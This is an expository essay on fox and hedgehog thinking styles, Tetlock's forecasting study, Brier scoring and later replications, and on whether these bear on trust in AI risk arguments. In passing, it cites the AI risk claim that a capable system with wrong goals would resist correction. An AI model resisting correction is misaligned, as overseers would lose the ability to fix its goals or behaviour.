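# Fox and hedgehog thinking in AI risk argument and forecasting

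## The fox, the hedgehog and how forecasts are scored

Fox and hedgehog are nicknames for two habits of thought. A hedgehog explains and predicts mainly from one general theory, while a fox draws on several partial models and adjusts them case by case. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored experts' predictions about world politics for twenty years. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he concluded that foxes give more realistic odds than hedgehogs.

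The distinction has since spread to arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction. LessWrong, a web forum, hosted much of the early argument, and its wiki entry *Cognitive style* cites Tetlock for the claim that foxes are better calibrated and more accurate. The same labels could be applied to the people arguing about AI risk. A pessimist who seems to reason from one theory of how intelligent agents behave looks like a hedgehog, and so does a sceptic who seems to reason from one theory of how new technologies spread. If hedgehogs forecast badly, perhaps both deserve less of a hearing, but that depends on what "fox" and "hedgehog" mean and on what counts as forecasting badly.

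### From a proverb to a questionnaire

The terms "fox" and "hedgehog" come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." The line survives because Zenobius, a Greek sophist, copied it into a collection of proverbs, and it may have been a common saying before any poet used it. Scholars disagree about its meaning. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote in *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953) that it may mean only that the hedgehog's one defence beats all the fox's cunning.

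Berlin took the line figuratively and used it to sort writers. Hedgehogs relate everything to a single central vision, and Berlin put Dante, Plato and Dostoevsky among them. Foxes, such as Shakespeare, Aristotle and Pushkin, pursue many ends that are often unrelated and sometimes contradictory. Berlin did not rank either type above the other or judge them by the accuracy of their predictions. He also warned that the distinction, if pressed, becomes "artificial, scholastic and ultimately absurd". Tolstoy, the essay's main subject, does not fit neatly into either group. Berlin hypothesized that Tolstoy was a fox by nature but believed in being a hedgehog, and therefore misdescribed his own work.

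Half a century later, Tetlock used the labels to make a claim about who gets things right. Tetlock wanted a way to score judgment that no political camp could dismiss, because camps that score themselves rarely find that they were wrong. For example, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the war said that the weapons would still be found. Others said that Iraq had moved them to Syria, or that overestimating the danger had been better than underestimating it. Tetlock proposed judging experts by whether their beliefs match what happens in the world, and by whether their thinking is consistent and changes with the evidence. Experts who did well on such tests did not cluster on the left or the right. "What experts think matters far less than how they think", Tetlock wrote, and used a somewhat expanded version of Berlin's distinction to describe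 the difference. Tetlock's foxes accept ambiguity and contradiction as permanent features of life, while the hedgehogs reach for formulaic solutions to ill-defined problems.

Tetlock measured the distinction in living experts with thirteen statements that respondents accept or reject. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reprints them and rescales Tetlock's statistical weights into points, so that total scores run from −54 for the purest hedgehog to 54 for the purest fox. The heaviest item, worth 7 points, describes Berlin's two types and has respondents place themselves between them. Three more concern how complex the world is, how near scholars are to parsimonious explanations of politics, and whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock. Together these four carry 19 of the 54 points. The other 35 come from statements about decisiveness, order and patience with other opinions,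 such as "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently" and "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". So roughly two thirds of the score has no direct connection with how many theories a person uses, and someone can score as a hedgehog by being quick and decisive.

### Style, content, ability and confidence

Cognitive style is how a person habitually thinks. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes it from what people think about and how well they can think.

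A person's conclusions do not show whether they are a fox or a hedgehog. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, gave the example of Karl Marx and Adam Smith, who both built highly complex arguments but reached opposite conclusions about economic policy. In AI, people with different styles can also reach the same conclusion. One person may expect catastrophe because a single theory of goal-seeking machines implies it. Another may expect it just as strongly for several separate reasons, such as commercial racing, poor security at the laboratories and the difficulty of inspecting what a model has learned. A moderate conclusion is not evidence of a fox either, since someone who puts 30% on every disputed claim because experts always disagree is applying a single rule.

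In practice, reasoning style and the content of people's views can still be correlated. When Tetlock analysed confidential interviews with 89 British members of parliament, moderate socialists reasoned in the most complex way, followed by moderate conservatives and then the extremes of both parties. His explanation was that people who hold two conflicting values about equally strongly, such as freedom and equality, cannot settle a question by dismissing one of them. This is a tendency in one group of politicians, so it does not justify inferring a particular person's reasoning style from how extreme their views are.

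Ability is also distinct from thinking style. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) distinguishes cognitive capacities, such as working memory and perceptual speed, from thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to seek out several points of view before deciding. A brilliant economist may run every question through one model, while a colleague of average ability may habitually consult four.

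Confidence is the easiest of these to mistake for style, partly because Tetlock's own questionnaire mixes the two. An investor who believes that market prices already contain all public information, and so refuses to predict any share price, applies one theory everywhere but has almost no confidence. A doctor who gets the same answer from five unrelated tests, on the other hand, has good reason to be nearly certain. Baron (2018) explains in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* that high confidence is justified when somebody has examined the possibilities extensively and the evidence strongly favors one of them. For example, if a person starts at even odds on a claim and then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is about 96%. If the three pieces are really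 the same evidence repeated, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A fox with several reasons can therefore be justified in holding a very extreme view, provided the reasons really are independent.

### Neighbouring traits

Psychologists have measured several traits that resemble fox-like thinking, and writers on forecasting often treat them as a single trait. Mellers and colleagues call them distinct but related features of cognitive flexibility, and measured three separately.

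Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer on some issue, or "any firm answer" rather than confusion or ambiguity, in the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Need for Closure*. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) traces its effects to the tendencies to reach an answer as soon as possible and to keep it for as long as possible. The questionnaire introduced in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) covers desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. Tetlock's thirteen statements plainly overlap with it, and Mellers and colleagues say that his measure draws on need for closure. But a person may want closure without being committed to any theory, and simply accept the first answer that comes. A patient theorist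 may also work within one framework for decades and leave most questions open.

Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Baron, who developed the concept, describes thinking as a search for possibilities, evidence and goals, followed by inference from what the search turns up. In good thinking, the search is as thorough as the stakes warrant, and neither the search nor the inference favours the answer that is already ahead. This doesn't depend on how many theories a person holds. A physicist who spends a career trying to break a single theory is an actively open-minded hedgehog, while a pundit who picks whichever of a dozen rules of thumb suits the party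 line is a fox in the narrow sense but not open-minded. The trait may matter for forecasting because it affects how people gather information, a link that Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) set out to test in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. Stanovich and Toplak report that high scorers do well on most tests of rational thinking but are no better than others at avoiding bias towards their own side, even though avoiding that bias is central to the concept.

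Integrative complexity is a property of what someone says or writes, and trained coders score it from the text. It combines differentiation, the number of aspects of a problem the speaker considers, with integration, how far the speaker connects them. In Tetlock's study of parliament, coders rated paragraph-length statements from 1 to 7. An example of a 1 is the statement that Britain had lived beyond its means and must tighten its belt, "as straightforward as that". In an example of a 7, the speaker describes the budget as a standing tension between welfare spending and private growth, and says that no simple rule can settle it and that much depends on the pound, the trade balance and unemployment. Complexity is different from being a fox, because a single grand theory can be extremely intricate, as Marx's was. Tetlock also notes that complexity has no necessary relation to being correct,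 so the speaker who called for belt-tightening may have been right.

### Scoring a forecast

Testing whether foxes forecast better than hedgehogs requires a way to score forecasts. The usual one, the Brier score, comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

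If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the distance is 0.25 and the score is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.75² = 0.5625. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Scores in this version run from 0 to 1. Another version adds up the squared distances for every possible outcome, including the event not happening, which the first forecaster gave a 25% chance. The 75% forecast then scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if the event happens, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues use this longer scale, as do many other studies of political forecasting, so readers comparing scores across papers have to check which version each one uses.

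Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes the probability is q and announces p, their expected score on the shorter scale is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. A person who believes 75% expects a score of 0.1875 if they say 75%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they say 100% to sound decisive.

The score is much less informative about rare events. If one person gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. It takes many such questions to tell which forecaster is more accurate. Questions about human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

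A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If it rains on 30 days out of 100 and Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben forecasts 60% on every wet day and 50% on every dry one. He is badly calibrated, but he separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so a listener who knew his pattern could always tell whether it would rain. The Brier score is the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus a term for how variable the weather is, which is the same for both forecasters.

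| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.223 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Variability of the weather | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.223 |

Ann wins narrowly, but most people would rather have Ben. "Foxes forecast better" could therefore mean that foxes can tell what is coming, or only that they claim less than hedgehogs do, which would be a much smaller achievement.

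### The argument about AI risk

If the people who argue about AI risk all had long records of scored forecasts, nobody would need to ask about their style. Style is attractive as a stand-in for records that do not exist, especially where the question is a catastrophe that may lie decades off. Spelled out, the argument for using it runs like this:

1. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs.
2. This holds for forecasts about AI as well as for politics.
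3. An arguer's cognitive style can be read from their work.
4. So hedgehogs who argue about AI risk, whether as pessimists or as sceptics, deserve less trust.
5. A fox, who already uses several models, supplies what a varied group of people would.

The conclusion about trust depends on all three claims above. The one with the weakest support is that published work reveals its author's cognitive style. No known study has measured the cognitive style of prominent AI risk arguers, so anyone who calls one of them a hedgehog is relying on impression. Tetlock had the same problem with American senators, whose speeches may have reflected how they wanted to influence colleagues and the press more than how they thought. That is one reason he turned to confidential interviews in Britain. Essays on AI risk are also written for an audience, and an author who weighed six considerations may publish only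 the one that makes the clearest case.

There is also a limit to how much less we should trust hedgehogs. Tetlock noted the irony that science prizes a hedgehog's virtue, the tenacity to reduce surface complexity to underlying simplicity. A hedgehog who gives poor probabilities might still have found the theory that everyone else's forecasts should take into account.

Even if foxes are the best individual forecasters, a fox might not be able to stand in for a group. Baron points out that scientists practise actively open-minded thinking "at least as a group, if not within the heads of individual scientists", because they earn publications and promotions by finding fault with one another's conclusions. On that account, a field of stubborn theorists can still correct itself. A fox working alone has several models but chose all of them, and has no rival who would gain professionally by showing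 that they share a mistake.

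## Tetlock's twenty-year study of expert forecasts

The claim that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs comes from a study that Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He began it in the 1980s, when he was 30 and the most junior member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), renowned experts made authoritative predictions at its meetings, and counterarguments did not change their minds. Many of the predictions flatly contradicted one another, so some had to be wrong, but nobody was tracking their accuracy.

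### How the study worked

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties. They took part anonymously because, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), wary professionals would not have cooperated otherwise.

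Each question offered three outcomes, and the expert rated how likely each one was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a country's economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who rated these outcomes 3, 6 and 1 was giving them probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%.

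This format probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Some give 82,361 probability estimates and others about 28,000 forecasts. At three estimates per forecast, 82,361 estimates would make about 27,454 forecasts, which is close to the smaller figure. Tetlock and Mellers's figure of about 29,000 fits less well and may be a loose rounding.

Most of the questions were about the next one, three or five years. Experts answered some questions in their own field and some outside it, and Tetlock called those working outside their field "dilettantes". He scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, the two skills that a Brier score combines, and compared the experts with several benchmarks.

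The best-known benchmark is the "chimp", which gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance every time. It is harder to beat than it sounds because it never puts a high probability on an outcome that doesn't happen. On the longer Brier scale, the chimp always scores 0.667. An expert who always puts 90% on one outcome and 5% on each of the others scores 0.015 when the favourite comes true and 1.715 when it doesn't, so the expert has to pick correctly about 62% of the time to match the chimp. An expert who picks correctly half the time with these probabilities clearly knows something, since guessing would succeed a third of the time, but still scores worse than the chimp.

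The other benchmarks were formulas. Base-rate rules give each outcome a probability equal to its frequency over some period. Extrapolation rules predict that each country's recent past will continue. The most elaborate, generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, predict a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities.

Tetlock used his thirteen-statement questionnaire to place the experts on the fox–hedgehog scale. In the rescaled version in *Quiz*, people move 5 points towards fox if they agree that they can usually see how both sides of a conflict could be right, and another 5 if they agree that they are eager to hear other opinions after making up their minds. They move 5 points towards hedgehog if they agree that people more often abandon good ideas too quickly than stick with bad ones too long. Disagreeing with any of these statements moves them 5 points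 the other way.

Respondents rate themselves, and anyone who has heard of Tetlock's result knows which answers are flattering. The follow-up post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the blogger who reprinted the questionnaire tried to correct for this and scored −7, a weak hedgehog. This bias is less of a concern for Tetlock's original experts, who filled in the questionnaire before his book made the result widely known.

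### Foxes, hedgehogs, chimps and formulas

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the book's accuracy scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scored zero.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.000 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years to be forecast | 0.000 |
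| Chimp | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |

The book's most famous result is that the average expert barely beat a dart-throwing chimp, Tetlock's image for random guessing. That average combines foxes, who did better than chance, with hedgehogs, who did worse. The gap between the two groups was four times the gap between the average expert and chance.

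Knowledge still has value, since Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for laypeople, did far worse than random guessing. Even so, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book in support when he said during the Brexit campaign that the country had had enough of experts, as Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. The book does show that experts are overconfident. Tetlock said in the same interview that events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

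Accuracy can also be measured as the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of forecasts accounts for, with 100% for perfect foresight. The best foxes scored about 20% and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the statistical models averaged 47%. The best humans therefore did far worse than the average model, even though comparing the best of one group with the average of the other favors the humans.

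The models' success complicates the usual lesson that people forecast well because they use many perspectives. An autoregressive model applies one method to every question, which sounds more like a hedgehog than a fox. Unlike a hedgehog, though, it has no theory of history to defend, and it gives large changes high probabilities only when past data support them. The poor scores for recent base rates show that forecasting from the record of similar cases can do worse than random guessing when the record comes from the wrong years.

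Collins reports that foxes beat hedgehogs on discrimination as well as calibration, so their advantage did not come only from making more cautious forecasts. Part of it, though, came from expecting less change. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that all the experts expected too much change and that hedgehogs overpredicted it most. A forecaster who leans towards the status quo will therefore do better on many questions without understanding any of them especially well.

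Of the factors Tetlock tested, cognitive style had the strongest relationship with accuracy. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference. Optimism about human potential, measured on a scale from "doomster" to "boomster", had a weak relationship with accuracy.

### Expertise, extremism and fame

On average, experts forecast about as well outside their own field as inside it. But foxes forecast better inside their field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, and their long-range forecasts there were especially poor.

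Tetlock's explanation, in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, is that hedgehogs use what they know selectively, to justify increasingly extreme predictions. A hedgehog who specializes in a country can always find another fact that fits their theory, while one who knows little about it has fewer facts to use and so makes a more modest forecast. If this is right, showing that a hedgehog knows a subject thoroughly does not answer doubts about their probabilities.

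Hedgehogs with extreme political views forecast far worse than moderate hedgehogs. Among foxes, extreme views hardly mattered, and LeCompte describes them as a slight help. Forecasts suffered when people combined an extreme position with a habit of fitting everything into it, so someone with unusual conclusions is not necessarily a bad forecaster.

Famous experts were slightly less accurate than obscure ones, though this was the strongest effect Tetlock found among facts about people's backgrounds and careers. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes his conclusion that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight."

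Famous experts may forecast poorly because of whom the media choose to make famous, rather than because of fame itself. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock imagined a television producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other lists sources of instability, then sources of stability, and concludes that probably not much will happen. The producer books the first. Audiences would then hear mostly from hedgehogs even if hedgehogs were a minority of experts, and the same could be true of public arguments about AI.

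### How experts responded to being wrong

Tetlock also studied how much experts changed their minds when events went against them. He judged these changes against Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a probability. He asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the world was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Those answers determine how much confidence an expert should gain or lose once the outcome is known.

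When their forecasts failed, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after being wrong. When their forecasts came true, foxes changed their confidence by 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 80%. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to about 36%. At these rates, a fox's would fall to 54% and a hedgehog's only to 72%. If the event does happen, confidence should rise to 92%, and the hedgehog's would reach 90%. A hedgehog with a mixed record can therefore grow more confident over time, because hedgehogs adjust much more fully to successes than to failures.

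Experts explained their failed forecasts in many ways. Someone who had forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could say that it almost did, since the 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point, or that it will leave eventually and only the timing was wrong. They could also call the forecast the right mistake, because it is better to prepare for a break-up that never comes than to be unprepared for one that does. LeCompte lists four more defences: the forecast's conditions were never met, an outside shock intervened, politics is hopelessly unpredictable, or the forecaster was unlucky. Both groups used these defences, but hedgehogs relied on them more. Collins observes that forecasters who had started out sure of their abilities sounded by the end as if they doubted that anyone could forecast at all.

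A defence of this kind can be true, and the referendum really was close. The best evidence against these defences is that almost nobody who claimed a near miss offered the same excuse to a rival. Tetlock had already found this double standard in 1998, when he studied close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took another course. Experts with a strong need for closure tended to accept close-call claims that rescued a failed forecast and to reject those that threatened a favoured account of the past.

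Faulty memory made the problem worse, because people who remember being right see no mistake to correct. Experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

### When open-mindedness made forecasts worse

If hedgehogs fail because they ignore alternatives, a natural remedy is to make them imagine some. Companies and governments use scenario exercises for this purpose. Participants work through several detailed futures before they forecast, in the hope of noticing possibilities they would otherwise miss.

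Tetlock tested how imagining detailed scenarios affects forecasts by asking experts whether Canada would break up. When they answered the plain question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the future into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities experts gave these branches added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Imagining a future in detail made it seem more likely, and foxes were readier than hedgehogs to take each new future seriously.

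Participants usually finish such an exercise by scaling their probabilities down to add up to 1. This doesn't correct the distortion, because some probabilities were inflated more than others. Say a fox starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't. After the fox considers many vivid routes to a break-up, the probabilities for those routes total 120%, and those for staying together total 90%. Scaling turns these into 57% and 43%, so the fox's probability of a break-up has nearly doubled, although the fox has learned nothing new about Canada.

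The foxes' accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores did not change. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, but the inflated probability totals are errors regardless of what happened to Canada. Writers on AI risk also often use detailed scenarios, both of catastrophe and of safe progress. Open-minded readers may be more likely than stubborn ones to overweight a future that an author describes at length.

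### Objections to the design

The study found a correlation between thinking style and accuracy, but it did not randomly assign people to a style. Perhaps able people tend to become foxes and would forecast well in any style. Or perhaps accuracy produces the style, because people who notice their own mistakes lose faith in grand theories. Tetlock can reply that education and experience did not predict accuracy, which rules out some alternatives, though education is only a rough guide to ability. Foxes and hedgehogs also responded differently to evidence, which suggests how style could affect accuracy. But the scenario exercises, which came closest to an experiment in making people more fox-like, made nobody more accurate. The study gives no reason to think that a hedgehog would forecast better by imitating a fox.

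Another worry is that Tetlock tested many possible explanations and reported the one that worked. The fox–hedgehog correlation was significant at the 1% level, meaning chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in a hundred tries. But if a researcher tests twenty unrelated traits, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The huge number of forecasts doesn't help much, because the sample for a question about thinking styles is the 284 forecasters, who were all forecasting the same stretch of history. The only real answer to this objection is to try the questionnaire on new forecasters and new questions, as later researchers did.

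The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. He says Tetlock left out questions that experts would find "dumb", which are the ones they agree on and usually get right. He adds that sorting the answers into three sensible ranges helped the chimps by ruling out absurd predictions, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan concludes that the study shows overconfidence only on questions without a solid expert consensus.

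This is a good objection to comparing experts with chimps. Collins replies that the chimp was never the right standard, and that experts also lost to simple extrapolation, which the choice of questions doesn't excuse. Adding easy questions would probably narrow the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, since both would get them right, but it is hard to see why it would put hedgehogs ahead. Disputed questions are also the ones on which people need to know whom to trust, and experts disagree about AI risk.

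The experts also had little reason to try hard. They filled in a survey, presumably often without much thought, and faced neither a prize for doing well nor embarrassment for doing badly. Tetlock and Mellers concede that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance". The lack of incentives could have hurt hedgehogs more than foxes, because a theory may need careful working through before it yields a number. Collins doubts that this explains much, since experts also did poorly in their own fields, where they should already have had worked-out models.

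### The case for hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane offered a different defence in *About this Issue* (2011), published in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound. Tetlock had mostly asked experts to predict what would happen. Cochrane says economists spend most of their time on what would happen if a government adopted some policy, such as how much revenue a tax rise would bring in. For such questions, he argues, it helps to hold on to a few basic principles and ignore distractions. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968, from a single line of reasoning, that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

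Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that conditional forecasts are very hard to score. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy that a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who turns out wrong can always say that the policy was different. They also doubted that hedgehogs would do better on conditional forecasts, because experts are no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting their results, and people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

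The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second doesn't address Cochrane's point. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of passing a tax cut, and the cut, if passed, has a 90% chance of raising the deficit. An economist could know the 90% while having no idea about the 20%. So experts who are bad at predicting policies, or combinations of events, may still be good at predicting what a given policy would do. Gardner and Tetlock accept that the idea deserves a proper test. Many arguments about AI risk are also conditional, for example that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction. The study provides little evidence about how well hedgehogs judge such claims.

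Hedgehogs can also point to big changes they predicted, but these successes alone don't show that any of them had unusual foresight. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, credits them with predicting civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But other hedgehogs forecast a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. When many people each predict a different upheaval, one of them will probably be right.

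Gardner and Tetlock accept that it is a value judgment whether a few spectacular hits are worth many false alarms. Failing to predict a war may well be much worse than preparing for one that never comes. That justifies acting on a small probability, but not exaggerating it. If war would cost an unprepared country 50 times as much as preparing, and preparing would prevent the whole loss, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 2%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 5% can therefore recommend preparing without overstating the risk.

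Tetlock tried several ways of changing the scoring to meet such complaints:

- Extra credit for confident forecasts that came true did not make up for the hedgehogs' many confident failures.
- Allowing for the difficulty of the questions raised both groups' scores and left hedgehogs behind.
- Corrections for disputed outcomes made little difference, because foxes and hedgehogs disputed them about equally often.
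- Partial credit for near misses did help hedgehogs, who had more of them, but it closed the gap only when Tetlock made the credit implausibly large.

Some hedgehogs said that their theories described the long run, and that five years was too short to test them. Tetlock answered that hedgehogs believed in incompatible long-run trends, so most of them had to be wrong. One of the theories could still be correct. The study provides little evidence on this, because it included only a few small exercises on periods of 10 and 25 years, and the last of those questions closed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. They had no measure of cognitive style for these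 forecasts. So the finding about foxes rests on forecasts of up to about five years, while many disputes about AI risk concern longer periods.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita rejected the choice between the fox and hedgehog styles. His method takes facts from experts on a country and feeds them into a single framework, game theory, which models how people with conflicting aims will act. He pointed out that the CIA and academic reviewers thought well of it. The economist Robin Hanson answered in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that reviewers and funders had approved of hedgehogs long before Tetlock, who added data on whether hedgehogs deserved that approval. Gardner and Tetlock thought such a hybrid might well be best, but they wanted it tested against the average forecast of the same experts. Beating 80% of the individual experts would not be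 enough, since a simple average often does that too.

Averaging also provides the best argument for consulting hedgehogs. Collins reports that the average of all the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. If one hedgehog gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, their Brier scores on the shorter scale average 0.41 whether or not the event happens, but a forecast halfway between them scores 0.25. Tetlock's hedgehogs included libertarians, socialists, environmental doomsters and technological optimists, so many of their errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out. Hedgehogs who all believed the same theory would have gained much less from averaging.

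## Whether the trait can be measured and predicts accuracy in later studies

Tetlock's questionnaire places people on a single scale from hedgehog to fox, which assumes the two are opposites. If he was right about accuracy, people nearer the fox end should also make better forecasts in studies with new forecasters and questions. Later researchers have examined both points, with mixed results.

### Fox and hedgehog as separate traits

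Meynhardt, Hermann and Anderer (2017) adapted Tetlock's questionnaire for German speakers and ran three studies, two in Switzerland and one in Germany, with a total of 17,072 people. They used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. If foxes and hedgehogs are opposites, people who agree with the hedgehog statements should disagree with the fox statements, and a single factor should account for both.

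The answers did not fit that pattern. Tetlock's thirteen statements at first split into three groups. The researchers then removed statements that did not clearly belong to any group, or that belonged to more than one, which left six in two groups of three. On a standard measure of misfit, where 0.05 is good and 0.08 is moderate, a one-factor model scored 0.10 and the final two-factor version scored 0.04.

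One factor, called hedgehogness, combines a liking for order, quick decisions and discomfort with ambiguity. The other, foxiness, is an interest in other people's viewpoints. The two correlate at 0.20, so people who scored high on one were slightly more likely to score high on the other. If they were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative.

Part of the positive correlation may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement. Respondents who scored high on both factors also rated their employers more highly than those who scored low on both, as would be expected if they agreed habitually. But the two factors also differ in how they relate to age. Hedgehogness rose with age, which accounted for 6% to 10% of its variation. Foxiness rose only very slightly, with age accounting for 1% or less of its variation. If the two were opposites, foxiness should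 have fallen with age about as much as hedgehogness rose.

So a person can be high on both, or low on both. A central banker might want clear rules and make up her mind fast, yet invite her sharpest critics to every meeting. A colleague might have no settled view of the economy and no interest in anyone else's. Tetlock's single score would place both people near the middle. The word "hedgehog" suggests both an orderly picture of the world and a refusal to listen, but someone whose work on AI shows the first may not have the second.

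Even these two factors may not capture what Berlin had in mind. All six remaining statements come from the need-for-closure questionnaire, while those about how complex the world is, or whether politics is more like a cloud or a clock, were dropped. The German version is therefore closer to a measure of need for closure than to a count of the theories a person uses.

It is also a rough measure. Reliability, which normally runs from 0 to 1, is how consistently a set of statements measures the same thing. The two short scales have reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.51, while Tetlock reported 0.81 for his. Length could account for most of this gap, since by the standard formula thirteen statements as good as these would have a reliability above 0.8. But the researchers had no more statements of that quality, because Tetlock's other seven had failed their tests. Scales like these can still give informative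 averages over thousands of people, but one person's score is a poor guide to how that person thinks.

These studies used general samples rather than political experts, and they did not score anyone's forecasts. A statement about how close scholars are to a simple explanation of politics probably means more to a political scientist than to a member of the Swiss public, so the mismatch did not surprise Meynhardt and colleagues. Answers to the statements may well correlate more strongly among experts, but even in his expert sample Tetlock found a second factor, decisiveness, alongside the main one.

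### Style against ability, training and teamwork

The larger test of accuracy came from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Beginning in 2011, five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others two years in a row. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 of its forecasters, who could choose from 199 questions over the two years.

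Some people were consistently better forecasters than others, so there were differences in skill that a trait might predict. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. On the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy.

Before forecasting, participants took tests of reasoning and political knowledge and answered questions about how they think. The researchers also assigned people at random to training in probability and to teams of about 15. The table lists how each measure correlated with the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means greater accuracy. The last column squares the correlation to give the share of the differences in accuracy that the measure can account for on its own. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together.

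| Measure | Correlation with Brier score | Share of differences in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating forecasts | −0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 | 9% |
| Abstract reasoning test | −0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge (second-year test) | −0.20 | 4% |
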